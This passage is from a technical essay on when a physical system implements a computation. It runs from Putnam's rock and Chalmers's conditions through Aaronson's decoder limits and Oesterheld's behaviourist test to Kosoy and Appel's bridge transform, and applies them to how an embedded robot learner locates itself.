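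The construction needs only an object that is never in the same state twice. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) explains that a digital counter would work. A rock that warms in the sun by 0.2 degrees a minute would also work. Suppose one program repeats the cycle wait, look, lift, and another alternates between on and off.

| Minute | Rock's temperature | First program | Second program |
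|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 °C | wait | on |
| 1 | 15.2 °C | look | off |
| 2 | 15.4 °C | lift | on |
| 3 | 15.6 °C | wait | off |
| 4 | 15.8 °C | look | on |
| 5 | 16.0 °C | lift | off |

If "wait" means "15.0 or 15.6 degrees", "look" means "15.2 or 15.8" and "lift" means "15.4 or 16.0", then the rock goes from "wait" to "look" both times, just as the first program does. With different labels, the rock also runs the second program. The same method works for longer runs if the table of labels is extended.

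Putnam's conclusion was weaker for automata with inputs and outputs. The object has to give the right outputs for its inputs, which a rock doesn't. If an object does, though, anyone can label its internal states to match any automaton with the same behaviour, so the test can't distinguish programs that behave alike but work differently.

Under the simple mapping account, every rock in the universe counts as running any program that takes no input, so for such a program the hypothesis "I am wherever this program is running" fits every rock. A robot's program does take input, but a mapping can treat the inputs of one particular run as part of the program, and then every rock counts as running that program too.

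### What the matter would have done

The rock's table covers only the six temperatures the rock actually had. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses multiplication to explain why this isn't enough. A device isn't a multiplier just because one of its runs can be mapped to 3 × 3 = 9. The device also has to give the right answers for all other inputs, including those nobody enters. A film of a calculator shows a 9 after somebody presses 3 × 3, but it would still show 9 whatever buttons the viewer pressed.

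Chalmers, the philosopher who proposed psychophysical laws, argued in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that the mapping must cover every state the program could be in, and that matter in any of the corresponding physical states would have to go on to the right next one. The rock fails this condition because, if a cloud had covered the sun at minute 2, the rock would have cooled from 15.4 to 15.2 degrees, and "look" would wrongly have followed "lift".

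Chalmers then showed that this condition isn't enough for automata without input. Any object that contains a reliable clock and a dial will satisfy it for every such automaton. Suppose the dial has three positions, one for each state in which the first program could start. If the program would go from "look" to "lift" in four minutes, the mapping labels the object "lift" when the dial is at "look" and the clock shows four minutes. Each starting state then has its own run, which would have occurred if somebody had set the dial to that state.

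Chalmers also requires the mapping to preserve the structure of the program's states. A program with 1,000 bits of memory has $2^{1000}$ possible states, and Putnam's mapping treats each as a single label. In what Chalmers calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of components, such as the 1,000 bits. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the matter, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The timer doesn't have 1,000 parts that interact this way, but a robot's memory chip does. The mapping for the chip also specifies which cell holds which bit of the data, so it contains a bridge rule.

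One difficulty is that the condition depends on circuits that are not active. Suppose an engineer cuts a wire that would carry current only if the robot saw a fire. While there is no fire, every voltage in the robot is the same as before, but the robot no longer runs its old program because it would now respond differently to a fire. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* raises the same difficulty about experience, which presumably depends only on what does happen. A robot forecasting its next frame should probably count the damaged machine as itself. A designer could allow this by checking only situations that are fairly likely to arise, but the result would then depend on a probability distribution that somebody has to choose.

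The condition also leaves open how one may divide matter into parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this precise with a theory of interventions. An intervention overrides one part of a system, for example by holding a variable at 1. Let $L$ be the physical system and $H$ the program, let $\tau$ translate physical states into program states, and let $\omega$ match each intervention $i$ on the physical system with one on the program. The condition is

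$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

So if someone changes part of the physical system, lets it run and translates the result, they must get the same answer as if they had made the matching change in the program and run that.

Their example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees, who must judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The obvious program checks whether the first two objects match ($B_1$) and whether the last two match ($B_2$), then answers yes if $B_1=B_2$. A different circuit represents the objects as four bits and also computes $B_1$. Its second part, $D_2$, outputs 1 if the number of ones among all four bits is even, which is already the answer. No part of the circuit compares the last two objects. Yet $B_1$ equals $D_2$ exactly when the last two match, so an analyst can define $B_2$ as "$B_1$ equals $D_2$". Under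 this translation the circuit meets the condition, but the interventions become odd. To imitate forcing $B_1$ to 1 in the program, the analyst has to hold the circuit's $B_1$ at 1 and also rebuild $D_2$ so that it depends only on the last two bits.

Whether this circuit runs the obvious program depends on which translations we allow. Geiger and others found the obvious program in neural networks that had learned the task, using only a rotation of the space of neuron activities as the translation. But Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, provided the network is large enough and its layers lose almost no information. Geiger and colleagues call this a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it holds even under the causal conditions that philosophers added to block his.

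Sutter and colleagues proved that these translations exist but found them very hard to construct in practice. Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition anyway, because an engineer can use each translation to control the network. They want stricter limits when the purpose is to predict what a system will do with new inputs. A robot has this purpose, since it is trying to predict what data it will receive next.

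### Work hidden in the mapping

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson proposed a limit in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). He considers a waterfall as a device that turns initial states into final states. If we number $n$ initial states and can number the final states however we like, the waterfall carries out any rearrangement we choose of the numbers from 1 to $n$. One rearrangement could turn the number of each chess position into the number of the position after the best move.

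Aaronson asks how anyone would use the waterfall to play chess. The player would have to encode the position as a state of the water, wait, and decode the final state into a move. Almost certainly, the only way to find the right numbering for the decoder is to work out the best move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that uses similar time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, regardless of how anyone interprets it.

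Limiting the length of the mapping excludes arbitrary renumberings, but not a decoder that ignores the water and searches through all possible chess games, because that decoder is a short program. A limit on running time excludes it, since the search takes something like $10^{60}$ steps. But a time limit alone would allow a decoder that looks up each answer in an enormous table, so a good test has to limit both length and running time.

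The limit also has to be tight enough for the program in question. David Wolpert and Jan Korbel consider this in their general definition of when a physical system emulates a computation. In Wolpert and Korbel (2025), *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, the physical system has states $X$ and laws $f$, and the computation has states $Y$ and rules $g$. An encoding $\varphi$ assigns to each computational state $y$ a set of physical states, and the sets for different $y$ don't overlap. The system emulates the computation if, for all times $t$ and $t'$ and all $y$,

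$$f(t,t',\varphi(y))\subseteq\varphi(g(t,t',y)).$$

For example, if the matter starts in any physical state that stands for "wait" and the laws of physics run for a minute, it must end up in a state that stands for "look". The requirement covers every $y$, including states that never occur. The definition still lets one system emulate infinitely many computations, since a machine that can run any program emulates each of them under a suitable encoding. A laptop that could run the robot's program usually isn't running it, so the robot has to check that the matter's present state is one the encoding uses.

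To keep the mapping from doing the computation itself, Wolpert and Korbel suggest that encoding and decoding should take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They worry that this limit may be too strict for a system that solves harder problems. But it is too loose for a practical robot, whose program itself runs in polynomial time, because a decoder within the limit could ignore the physical system and run the whole program.

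Complexity theorists had met the same difficulty in identifying the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. They compare problems by translating one into another, and if the translator may use polynomial time, it can solve the problem itself and every problem counts as hardest. They therefore allow the translator only logarithmic working memory. For an input of a million bits, that is a small multiple of 20 bits, not counting the input, which the translator can read but not change. Aaronson draws the general rule that the mapping must be weaker than the computation it is supposed to reveal. As of 2011, computer scientists strongly believed, but had not proved, that an algorithm limited to logarithmic memory can solve fewer problems than one limited to polynomial time.

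These results concern problems of unlimited size, but a particular robot has a fixed size. A designer would have to replace the classes with a budget, such as 2,000 bits of decoder and 1,000 steps per reading, and the choice of numbers can change the verdict. For example, a computer can run the robot's program on encrypted data without ever decrypting them, so that only somebody with the key can easily read the robot's memory. The decoder has to contain the key, so whether the program counts as running there depends on whether the key fits the budget.

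Some ambiguity remains even among the mappings that take the fewest bits and least time. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives the example of a logic gate whose output is at 5 volts only if both inputs are. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", its output is true whenever at least one input is, so it computes OR. Flipping every label takes hardly any bits or time. This usually doesn't harm a learner that looks for its own program, because the flipped labels give a different program. The exception is a program that stays the same when the labels are flipped, such as one that outputs whichever value at least two of its three inputs have. If a chip's input voltages are high, high and low and its output is high, it runs this program on 1, 1 and 0 under one mapping and on 0, 0 and 1 under the other. Both mappings pass every test so far, but they imply opposite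 percepts. A realistic program would contain some step that breaks the symmetry, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Robust parts, functions and users

Other philosophers and scientists look for the missing condition in the system's physics or purpose. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) argues that a rock does not compute its own trajectory, because a computing system must realise its abstract states robustly and its physical processes must preserve the transitions between those states. A memory cell that should be at 5 volts still counts as a 1 at 4.6, whereas a draught that cools the rock by 0.2 degrees changes its assigned state from "look" to "wait". The robustness requirement excludes most accidental mappings and can be checked by simulating small disturbances. However, a well-made clock is also robust, and somebody has to decide which disturbances count.

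Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, in *Physical Computation* (2015), adds the requirement that a computer have a purpose. It defines a computer as a mechanism whose function is to process inputs according to a rule that concerns only differences between states, not what the states are made of. Rocks have no such function. Piccinini explains functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms, which fits calculators and brains. But a learner using this definition would have to find the organisms in its world model before it could find itself. A brain that a random fluctuation assembled for one second, known in cosmology as a Boltzmann brain, would arguably have no function and so compute nothing. This doesn't help an agent rule out being a Boltzmann brain, because such a brain would go through the same steps as an ordinary one, and the definition gives the agent no evidence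 about which kind it has.

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini require physical states to carry exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational states they stand for. The rock's table seems to violate this condition, because a temperature of 15.6 degrees shows that the program is at its fourth step, whereas "wait" could be the first or the fourth. The table works because the rock's temperature indicates how long the run has lasted, information that a genuine three-state machine would have lost. Unlike function, this condition doesn't depend on organisms. But applying it requires first deciding which physical variables make up the machine's state, since the warmth of a computer's casing also carries information about what the computer did earlier.

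*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a wall a score of about zero, because relabelling the wall's molecules doesn't make it produce independent outputs for different inputs. The score separates walls from machines that respond to their inputs, but a learner also needs to know which program a machine runs.

*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon, 2013) treats computing as something a user does with a physical system. *Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates* (2026) presents their test as a square with two routes to a result. To add 2 and 3 with an electronic adder, a user sets voltages that represent the two numbers, lets the circuit settle and translates the result back. The other route is to do the sum in the abstract. If the two results agree to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, the circuit performs the addition, given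 that way of representing numbers. According to *An Atemporal Model of Physical Complexity* (2018), the user must also have a sufficiently correct theory of how the system behaves. Someone who has to know the answer already to read it off a waterfall has no such theory, and for the same reason Putnam's rock doesn't compute.

The tolerance is an improvement, since a strict test would reject a chip after a single stray bit. But it isn't obvious who counts as the user of a brain. If the robot is the user of its own chip, then anyone trying to work out which matter is the robot must already know what the robot uses. The user-based account describes engineering well, and it can help a robot whose designers write down how its chip represents data. Wolpert and Korbel similarly distinguish computers whose builders chose the decoding in advance from systems such as brains, for which scientists have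 to infer one.

### Finding oneself by behaviour

*Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory* (2017), by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, gives an example in which the right choice depends on what counts as running an agent's program. There are two possible worlds, each with an agent in a room with a button. The agents are similar and want the same things. The button in the first world creates one unit of value, and the one in the second destroys 50. You know that the agent in the first world runs your program. If the agent in the second does too, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing has an expected value of $0.5\times1-0.5\times50=-24.5$. If it doesn't, you must be in the first world, and pressing gains one unit.

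Oesterheld considered a test under which a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output, regardless of its inner workings. He first rejected the test because merge sort and insertion sort, two different methods of putting a list in order, always give the same result, but he thought that their "subjective experiences" differ. He soon came to view the test more favourably. *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017) treats an agent's present decision as an algorithm with its input already fixed. Something else is an instance of the agent if the agent believes that the two give an output $x$ under exactly the same conditions.

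He answers the sorting example by saying that the difference between the two routines matters only if the agent can notice it. An agent that can inspect its sorting routine could print a description of it, and its output would then differ from that of an agent with the other routine. An agent that can't inspect the routine has no experience of it that could differ.

The proposal still needs an interpretation, a function that maps a history of the world to an output such as "lift". An interpretation that calculated the agent's decision without using the history would imply that every rock runs the agent's computation. Oesterheld calls these joke interpretations. To exclude them, he suggests limiting the interpretation's computing power, or admitting only interpretations that the agent can easily predict, since an agent that doesn't yet know its own decision can't predict a function that calculates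 it. So the behaviourist approach needs the same limits as the structural ones.

A lookup table is a hard case for the behaviourist test. Suppose somebody lists the robot's decision for every possible history of 100 bits of input. The list has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ rows and would weigh 25 tonnes even if each row took a single carbon atom. A machine that finds the right row and carries out the decision passes the behaviourist test but fails Chalmers's, because it has no parts that interact as the robot's bits of memory do. The machine's reports about itself don't reveal the difference. If the robot would print "I use merge sort" after some history, the row for that history contains the sentence, and the machine prints it although it sorts nothing.

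Oesterheld's verdict on the table is reasonable for making decisions. If the robot decides to lift, the machine will lift too, so the robot should consider the consequences of both lifts. The verdict is less useful for forecasting percepts. The robot may have data about its own memory use, but the machine has no such memory for the data to correspond to. A bridge rule from the machine's states to those data would have to calculate them from the inputs, and the limits on mappings are meant to exclude such hidden calculation.

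A perfect copy of the robot in an identical room rightly passes the behaviourist test, and it passes the structural tests too. None of these tests determines which of the two the robot is, so the robot still needs a rule for dividing its probability between them. When the copies' cameras show different frames, they become different algorithms in Oesterheld's sense because their inputs differ. If somebody cuts the wire to the copy's motor, whether the copy still counts as running the robot's computation depends on what the interpretation treats as the output. It counts if the output is the decision stored in memory, but not if the output is the current in the motor.

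Oesterheld suspected that there is no objective fact about whether a physical process runs a given algorithm, since there seems to be no way to test it. A commenter replied that there would then be no objective fact about whether an agent exists, and so no objectively correct decision theory either. Oesterheld partly agreed and compared decision theories to priors and goals, which also rest on something that nobody can justify further.

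He also described a way to avoid the test. The agent pretends to be a non-physical entity that exists in every possible world, and considers only how its decision correlates with events there. It therefore never presses the button, even if the second world clearly contains no instance of the agent. This works only if the agent cares about correlations. If it considered only what its actions cause, it would be indifferent between them, because a fictional entity causes nothing.

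### When a Turing machine embeds an algorithm

Soares left open what it means for a Turing machine to "embed" a learner's algorithm. A test for this can use only the machine's program and the learner's, so it can't refer to functions or users unless somebody first defines organisms and users in terms of symbols on a tape. The other conditions are easier to state for a Turing machine than for a rock, because anyone can stop the simulation, change a symbol and run it again.

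One candidate definition combines Wolpert and Korbel's emulation with Aaronson's limit on the decoder. A Turing machine $M$ embeds an algorithm $A$ for $n$ steps if a decoder with fixed limits on its length, time and memory translates the tape of $M$ into states of $A$, and the translation still holds after changes to the tape that correspond to changes in $A$'s memory. The definition can include Chalmers's requirement of separate parts by requiring each bit of $A$ to come from its own region of the tape. It also has to let one step of $A$ take many steps of $M$, since a simulated universe needs many calculations for each step of a robot inside it. Wolpert and Korbel mention this extension but leave it out to keep the notation simple.

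This test is computable but extremely slow. The budget allows only a finite number of decoders, so a program can try them all on a finite stretch of history and a finite list of changes. But no program can decide in general whether a given machine will ever embed $A$. A machine could run an arbitrary program and start $A$ only if that program stops, and Turing proved that no general method predicts which programs stop. The test can therefore confirm an embedding but can't always rule one out. Soares expected any answer to be impractical and probably uncomputable, so these limits wouldn't have disqualified the test for him.

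The decoder is a bridge rule, and its bits count towards the location cost. The test also requires it to reproduce the algorithm's entire memory as well as its percepts. If the readings from a cloud of dust are effectively random, a decoder applied to them fails this test almost at once. Suppose that $A$ has 1,000 bits of memory and that the decoder may be up to 2,000 bits long. A given decoder then matches one step of $A$ with probability $2^{-1000}$. There are about $2^{2001}$ decoders, so a few could match two steps by luck, but the chance that any matches three is about 1 in $2^{999}$.

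The calculation assumes that the decoder can't run $A$ itself. Whether that holds depends on the budget, which nobody has derived from anything more basic. Nobody has derived the behaviourist test's choice of interpretations either. Infra-Bayesian physicalism replaces the search for decoders with an operation called the bridge transform, which has its own criterion.

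## The bridge transform of infra-Bayesian physicalism

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed that a world runs a program if the world would look different had the program given a different output. This criterion needs neither a decoder nor a budget. A calculator that shows 63 after somebody enters 7 × 9 meets it, because the calculator would have shown 64 if 7 × 9 were 64. Putnam's warm rock fails it for almost every program, because the rock's temperature would be the same whatever the program's output, and relabelling the temperatures doesn't change that.

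The phrase "had the program given a different output" needs a definition, since a program that computes 7 × 9 could not have output 64. Kosoy and Appel let an agent be uncertain about the outputs of programs, much as it can be about the weather. Ordinary probability cannot express the kind of uncertainty this requires, so they use infra-Bayesianism, which they had developed earlier.

### Beliefs judged by the worst case

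An ordinary Bayesian assigns one probability to each event, while an infra-Bayesian holds a set of probability distributions and judges each action by its expected loss under the least favourable one. Suppose the robot believes the probability that its gripper will hold a cup is between 0.4 and 0.7. Dropping the cup has a loss of 1, and leaving it on the table has a loss of 0.5. In the worst case, lifting the cup has an expected loss of 0.6, so the robot leaves it. A Bayesian who settled on the midpoint, 0.55, would expect a loss of 0.45 and lift it.

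Knightian uncertainty leaves the probability itself open. An embedded reasoner needs this kind of uncertainty because the reasoner is smaller than its world, so none of its hypotheses can describe the world completely. Kosoy gave an example in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. In a stream of bits, the even bits follow a pattern that the agent could learn, but the odd bits follow no rule that it has thought of. A Bayesian that wrongly assumes the odd bits are fair coin tosses may never settle on the right pattern for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian can leave the odd bits completely open. As long as the true process is in the set of processes it considers possible, its expected result is at least as good as the worst case in that set.

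### Joint beliefs about programs and physics

A hypothesis in this theory covers two kinds of fact, one of which is what programs output. The set $\Gamma$ contains every way of assigning outputs to programs. If only two programs matter and each prints 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has four members. One member is correct, but the agent doesn't know which because it has not run every program. Programs that never finish are also assigned an output, which does no harm because nothing in the world could contradict it.

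The set $\Phi$ contains the possible physical states, or whole histories, of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one can describe the world as tiles and another as quantum fields.

A physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of distributions over pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ belongs to $\Gamma$ and $x$ to $\Phi$. The pairing expresses how physics depends on computation. For example, in a hypothesis about a working calculator, the screen in $x$ displays the value that $y$ assigns to 7 × 9, even when that value is 64.

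The bridge transform, $\mathrm{Br}$, adds a third item to each pair, a subset $\alpha$ of $\Gamma$ containing the output assignments that the physical state leaves open. If every member of $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the physical state fixes that output and the world runs the program. If the members disagree, the world runs the program only in part or not at all.

Let $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ be the set of pairs $(y,\alpha)$ in which $y$ is a member of $\alpha$. A distribution $\theta$ over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if and only if it meets two conditions:

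1. $\operatorname{supp}\theta\subseteq\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi$.
2. For every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, $\ \mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\,\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi}\,(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\in\Theta$.

Condition 1 means that the correct outputs are always among those that physics leaves open. Condition 2 is easiest to follow from right to left:

- The function $s$ rewrites the program outputs, replacing $y$ with $s(y)$, while $\alpha$ and the physical state stay the same.
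- The symbol $\chi$ deletes the probability of every triple whose new outputs are no longer in $\alpha$.
- The symbol $\mathrm{pr}$ drops $\alpha$, which leaves a distribution over pairs.

The result must already be in $\Theta$, which means the original hypothesis must allow every change to the outputs that is consistent with the physical state.

The members of these sets are, strictly speaking, "contributions", which are like distributions but can add up to less than one because probability may have been deleted. Each set must also be closed and convex, and must include every contribution smaller than one of its members.

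### A program and a lamp

Suppose there is only one program, which prints 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. A lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if the output is 0. If the world does not run the program, then $\alpha$ contains both outputs.

The event "idle, and the lamp is lit" can have probability at most 0.2. Condition 2 lets us rewrite the output to 1, where the hypothesis allows the lit lamp at most 0.9, or to 0, where it allows at most 0.2, and both limits apply. The same steps give a limit of 0.1 for "idle, and the lamp is dark".

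| | Probability if the output is 1 | Probability if the output is 0 | Most that can go to "idle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lamp dark | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The program is therefore idle with probability at most 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for any one program with two outputs, the upper limit on this probability is one minus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Here the distance is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

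The number can be explained by a lamp that shows the output correctly 70% of the time and otherwise ignores the program and lights two times out of three. It lights with probability 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.2 when the output is 0, as in the hypothesis. The program needs to run only in the 70% of cases in which the lamp depends on it.

Kosoy and Appel also show that mixing hypotheses can destroy information. Under one hypothesis, the lamp is lit exactly when the output is 1, and under the other, exactly when it is 0. The program certainly runs under each. But in an even mixture of the two, the lamp is lit half the time whatever the output is, so the distance is zero and the program may be idle. Someone who saw the lamp without knowing how it was wired would learn nothing about the output.

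The agent therefore transforms each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states, and only then mixes the results according to its prior. Kosoy and Appel prove that this gives the same result as mixing hypotheses whose physical states record which hypothesis they belong to.

The transform passes several other tests. Dropping $\alpha$ from its result gives back the original hypothesis. Including programs whose outputs follow from those of other programs makes no difference, so the agent can leave them out and calculate their outputs later.

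The definition does not limit how hard it may be to read the output from the physical state. A computer that works on encrypted data counts as running the program if the key exists anywhere in the state, because the data and the key together determine the output. Under the criteria that rely on a limited decoder, it was unclear whether such a computer runs the program.

The lack of a limit also makes the criterion easy to meet. A film of a calculator fails Chalmers's test but passes this one, because the film would have shown something else if the multiplication had come out differently. If someone ran the robot's program to print a table of its decisions for every possible history, the world would count as running the program on all of those histories.

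### Why a single distribution is not enough

The transform works only for beliefs with Knightian uncertainty about outputs. Suppose that a Bayesian thinks the program has a 60% chance of outputting 1 and a 40% chance of outputting 0, and that the lamp is always dark. The lamp doesn't depend on the program, so the program should be idle.

Let $u$ be the probability that the program is idle, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the probabilities that it runs and prints 1 or 0. If we rewrite every output to 1, the idle cases move to output 1 and the cases where the program ran and printed 0 disappear. The hypothesis gives output 1 a probability of 0.6, so $u+r_1\le 0.6$. Rewriting every output to 0 gives $u+r_0\le 0.4$. Adding the two, we get

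$$u+(u+r_1+r_0)\le 1.$$

If the probabilities in brackets add up to one, $u$ must be zero, and the program runs even though nothing depends on it. Only a contribution that leaves some probability unassigned can put any probability on "idle". Kosoy summarizes this by saying that under Bayesian hypotheses, more or less all programs always run. The Bayesian claims to know something about the output, and the transform allows such knowledge only if the physical world contains it.

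By the same rule, a program counts as running under any hypothesis that includes its output as an established fact, whatever the physics is like. Two agents who know different amounts of mathematics could then disagree about which programs the world runs. Kosoy and Appel's partial answer is that an agent that has learned the fact is part of the world, so the world's physical state now contains the fact. A second agent who knows that the first is rational should agree that the fact is there. Kosoy and Appel say only that the verdict on which programs run may be objective in some sense, and that nobody has worked out a formal theory of it.

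### How an agent finds itself

The robot can now look for itself in a physical hypothesis without using coordinates. Its source code is a program that takes the history of its percepts and actions and returns the next action. The robot can have access to this code because a program can be written to contain its own source. The robot then asks whether the world runs the code on a particular history.

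In the interview, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with "red room" as the input and two possible outputs, raising the left hand and raising the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. If the world is the same in both, nothing in it depends on what the agent does in a red room, so the hypothesis does not definitely predict that the agent will see one.

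The transform does not count copies, so it makes no difference whether a world runs the program once or eighty times on the same input. Kosoy thinks the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear how many copies run on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires. Under the transform, the 90 extra copies in Dai's example of the prisoner and the ten-sided die add no weight, so the prisoner should answer "not 0", as Dai thought.

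Like an updateless agent, the robot chooses a whole policy before any percepts arrive. It gives each policy $\pi$ the score

$$L(\pi)=\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{y,\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha)\,L(y,\alpha),$$

where $L(y,\alpha)$ is the loss when the outputs are $y$ and physics leaves $\alpha$ open. The maximum is over the contributions in the transformed prior in which the agent's program acts as $\pi$ prescribes. The agent picks the policy with the lowest score.

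This method never updates on percepts, but they still count as evidence. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.9 to a hypothesis under which its program runs only on red frames, and 0.1 to one under which it runs only on green frames. The policy's response to a green frame doesn't affect the loss under the first hypothesis, so it depends only on the second. The robot therefore responds to a green frame as if the frame had refuted the first hypothesis.

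Kosoy and Appel think that this lets the agent reason about its own origins. A hypothesis may describe a world with no copy of the agent, but hypotheses that make the agent's existence likely have more influence on what it does. A theory such as evolution therefore gains support by explaining why the agent exists. A separated agent has no use for such an explanation because its model assumes the agent exists. A hypothesis under which the program runs on every possible history has little influence, since everything happens whatever the agent does.

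Somebody could give the robot false memories by running its code on a history that never took place. If the robot had to take responsibility for what it does in every such simulation, it could not trust its memory, and so could not learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold an agent to its policy only on histories where the world also ran its code at every earlier step and the actions in the history are the ones it would have chosen. Sleep or anaesthesia causes no trouble, since the sequence of percepts and actions just continues afterwards. They call this definition tentative because they had only one result supporting it.

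### Recovering the separated agent

Infra-Bayesian physicalism should agree with the separated-agent model where that model works. Kosoy and Appel translate the model into their theory by letting $\Gamma$ contain the agent's possible policies and $\Phi$ contain complete sequences of actions and percepts. The translated hypothesis leaves the policy unspecified and lets the environment determine the sequence.

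For example, a robot that sees either a red or a green frame and then lifts or waits has four possible policies. If it saw red and lifted, two policies are consistent with what happened, "always lift" and "lift on red, wait on green". These two form $\alpha$. Both lift on red but they differ on green, so the world ran the robot's program only on the red frame.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the program runs on exactly the histories that occur, and that every policy has the same expected loss as in the separated-agent model. The proof requires that the environment does not depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. The two models can disagree if, say, a predictor simulates a selfish agent in such a situation, because the physicalist agent treats the simulated experience as its own and the separated agent does not. Kosoy and Appel also extend the result to an agent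 with a computer, as long as the programs on it are unrelated to the agent's own behaviour.

### Whether the bridge has gone

Kosoy and Appel claim that physicalist hypotheses require no bridge rules, and so avoid the length penalty those rules would add. They are right that the penalty for locating the agent disappears from the hypothesis. A physical description needs no coordinates for the robot and no code that turns fields into pixels. If somebody mounts the robot's camera upside down, the hypothesis describes a camera in that position, which implies that the world runs the robot's program on inverted frames.

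But the hypothesis still has to describe how physical states depend on the outputs of programs. Filan asked how much work it takes to specify this dependence. Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a prior that allows any dependence, or none, and narrows the possibilities using evidence. Like the original bridge hypotheses, these are revisable beliefs about how two kinds of description fit together. A bridge hypothesis, however, connects physics to one agent's percepts, while $\Theta$ connects physics to computation in general, with no special place for the agent.

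The source code now locates the agent. It is much longer than a set of coordinates, but hypotheses don't have to include it because the agent is that code. Its length also protects against strange hypotheses. A separated learner could add an exception for the first black frame in about 15 bits, whereas Kosoy and Appel estimate that a physicalist hypothesis singling out the robot's black frames would have to be longer by about the length of the robot's source code. Simulators can still try to deceive such an agent, but without an advantage from shorter bridges, their hypotheses need not be overwhelmingly more probable than the truth.

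For a selfish agent, the physicalist theory is equivalent to a separated-agent model with an unusual prior, so Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable way of predicting, includes physicalist reasoning. But a program that specifies this unusual prior has to contain the agent's source code. If the shortest version of the code takes a million bits, Solomonoff's prior gives physicalist reasoning a weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and a learner that starts from it may make as many as a million mistakes before it reasons the same way. Likewise, a separated-agent hypothesis translated into physicalist terms contains the agent's source code, so an intelligent physicalist gives little weight to the idea that it is separate from its world.

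Kosoy later considered a variant for an artificial agent that is supposed to serve a human user who does not think like a physicalist. Each hypothesis in this variant still needs a bridge rule, an extra mapping from physical states to the user's percepts and actions, and the length of this rule counts against the hypothesis. Kosoy accepts the resulting errors because the user would make the same ones.

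Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism". In this theory, a physical description has meaning only when combined with beliefs about computation, whereas the old name suggested that physics comes first.

### Values defined over computations

The loss $L(y,\alpha)$ depends on what programs print and which of them the world runs, not on physical states. Each hypothesis has its own set $\Phi$ of physical states, so an agent whose goals referred to tiles would have no goals in a world of quantum fields. Mapping every $\Phi$ onto one fixed list of valuable things would let the agent keep its goals across hypotheses, but the mapping would be another bridge rule with the same weaknesses. For example, a hypothesis could add, with little extra complexity, that a constant of nature doubles once all paperclips are red.

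A selfish agent defines its losses in terms of its own program, so it wants the world to run its code on pleasant inputs. An agent that cares about other things needs a program that defines them. For an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, that program calculates the automaton's next state. A history full of gliders counts as real if the world runs the calculations that lead to it. The same method should work for diamonds, given a theory of physics precise enough to define diamond, although Kosoy and Appel had not worked out what to do if that theory involves chance.

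Under this definition, a simulated diamond is as good as a physical one, a consequence Kosoy accepts. A quantum world that simulates a classical one and a classical world that simulates a quantum one can be equally good for such an agent, because the same computations run in both. The theory therefore has no way to express a preference for physical diamonds over simulated ones.

### The monotonicity principle

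In the lamp example, the probability that the program was idle had an upper limit of 0.3 but no lower limit. The transform can establish that a program runs, but not that it is idle. Kosoy and Appel explain that someone who looked at the world in finer detail might discover a feature that depends on the program.

An agent that judges by the worst case cannot act on a preference for a program to be idle, because in the worst case the program always runs. The table shows the worst-case loss of two agents, one that loses 1 if the program is idle and one that loses 1 if it runs.

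| | Lamp depends on the program, as before | Somebody has cut the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants the program to run | 0.3 | 1 |
| Agent that wants the program idle | 1 | 1 |

The agent that wants the program not to run gains nothing by cutting the wire. A preference can affect behaviour only if running more computations is never worse under it. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

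Suppose that a selfish agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. Having neither must be the worst outcome and having both must be the best, however much the agent dislikes green. Kosoy and Appel give a selfish agent the loss

$$L_{\text{phys}}=\min_{h}\ \max_{d\supseteq h}L(d),$$

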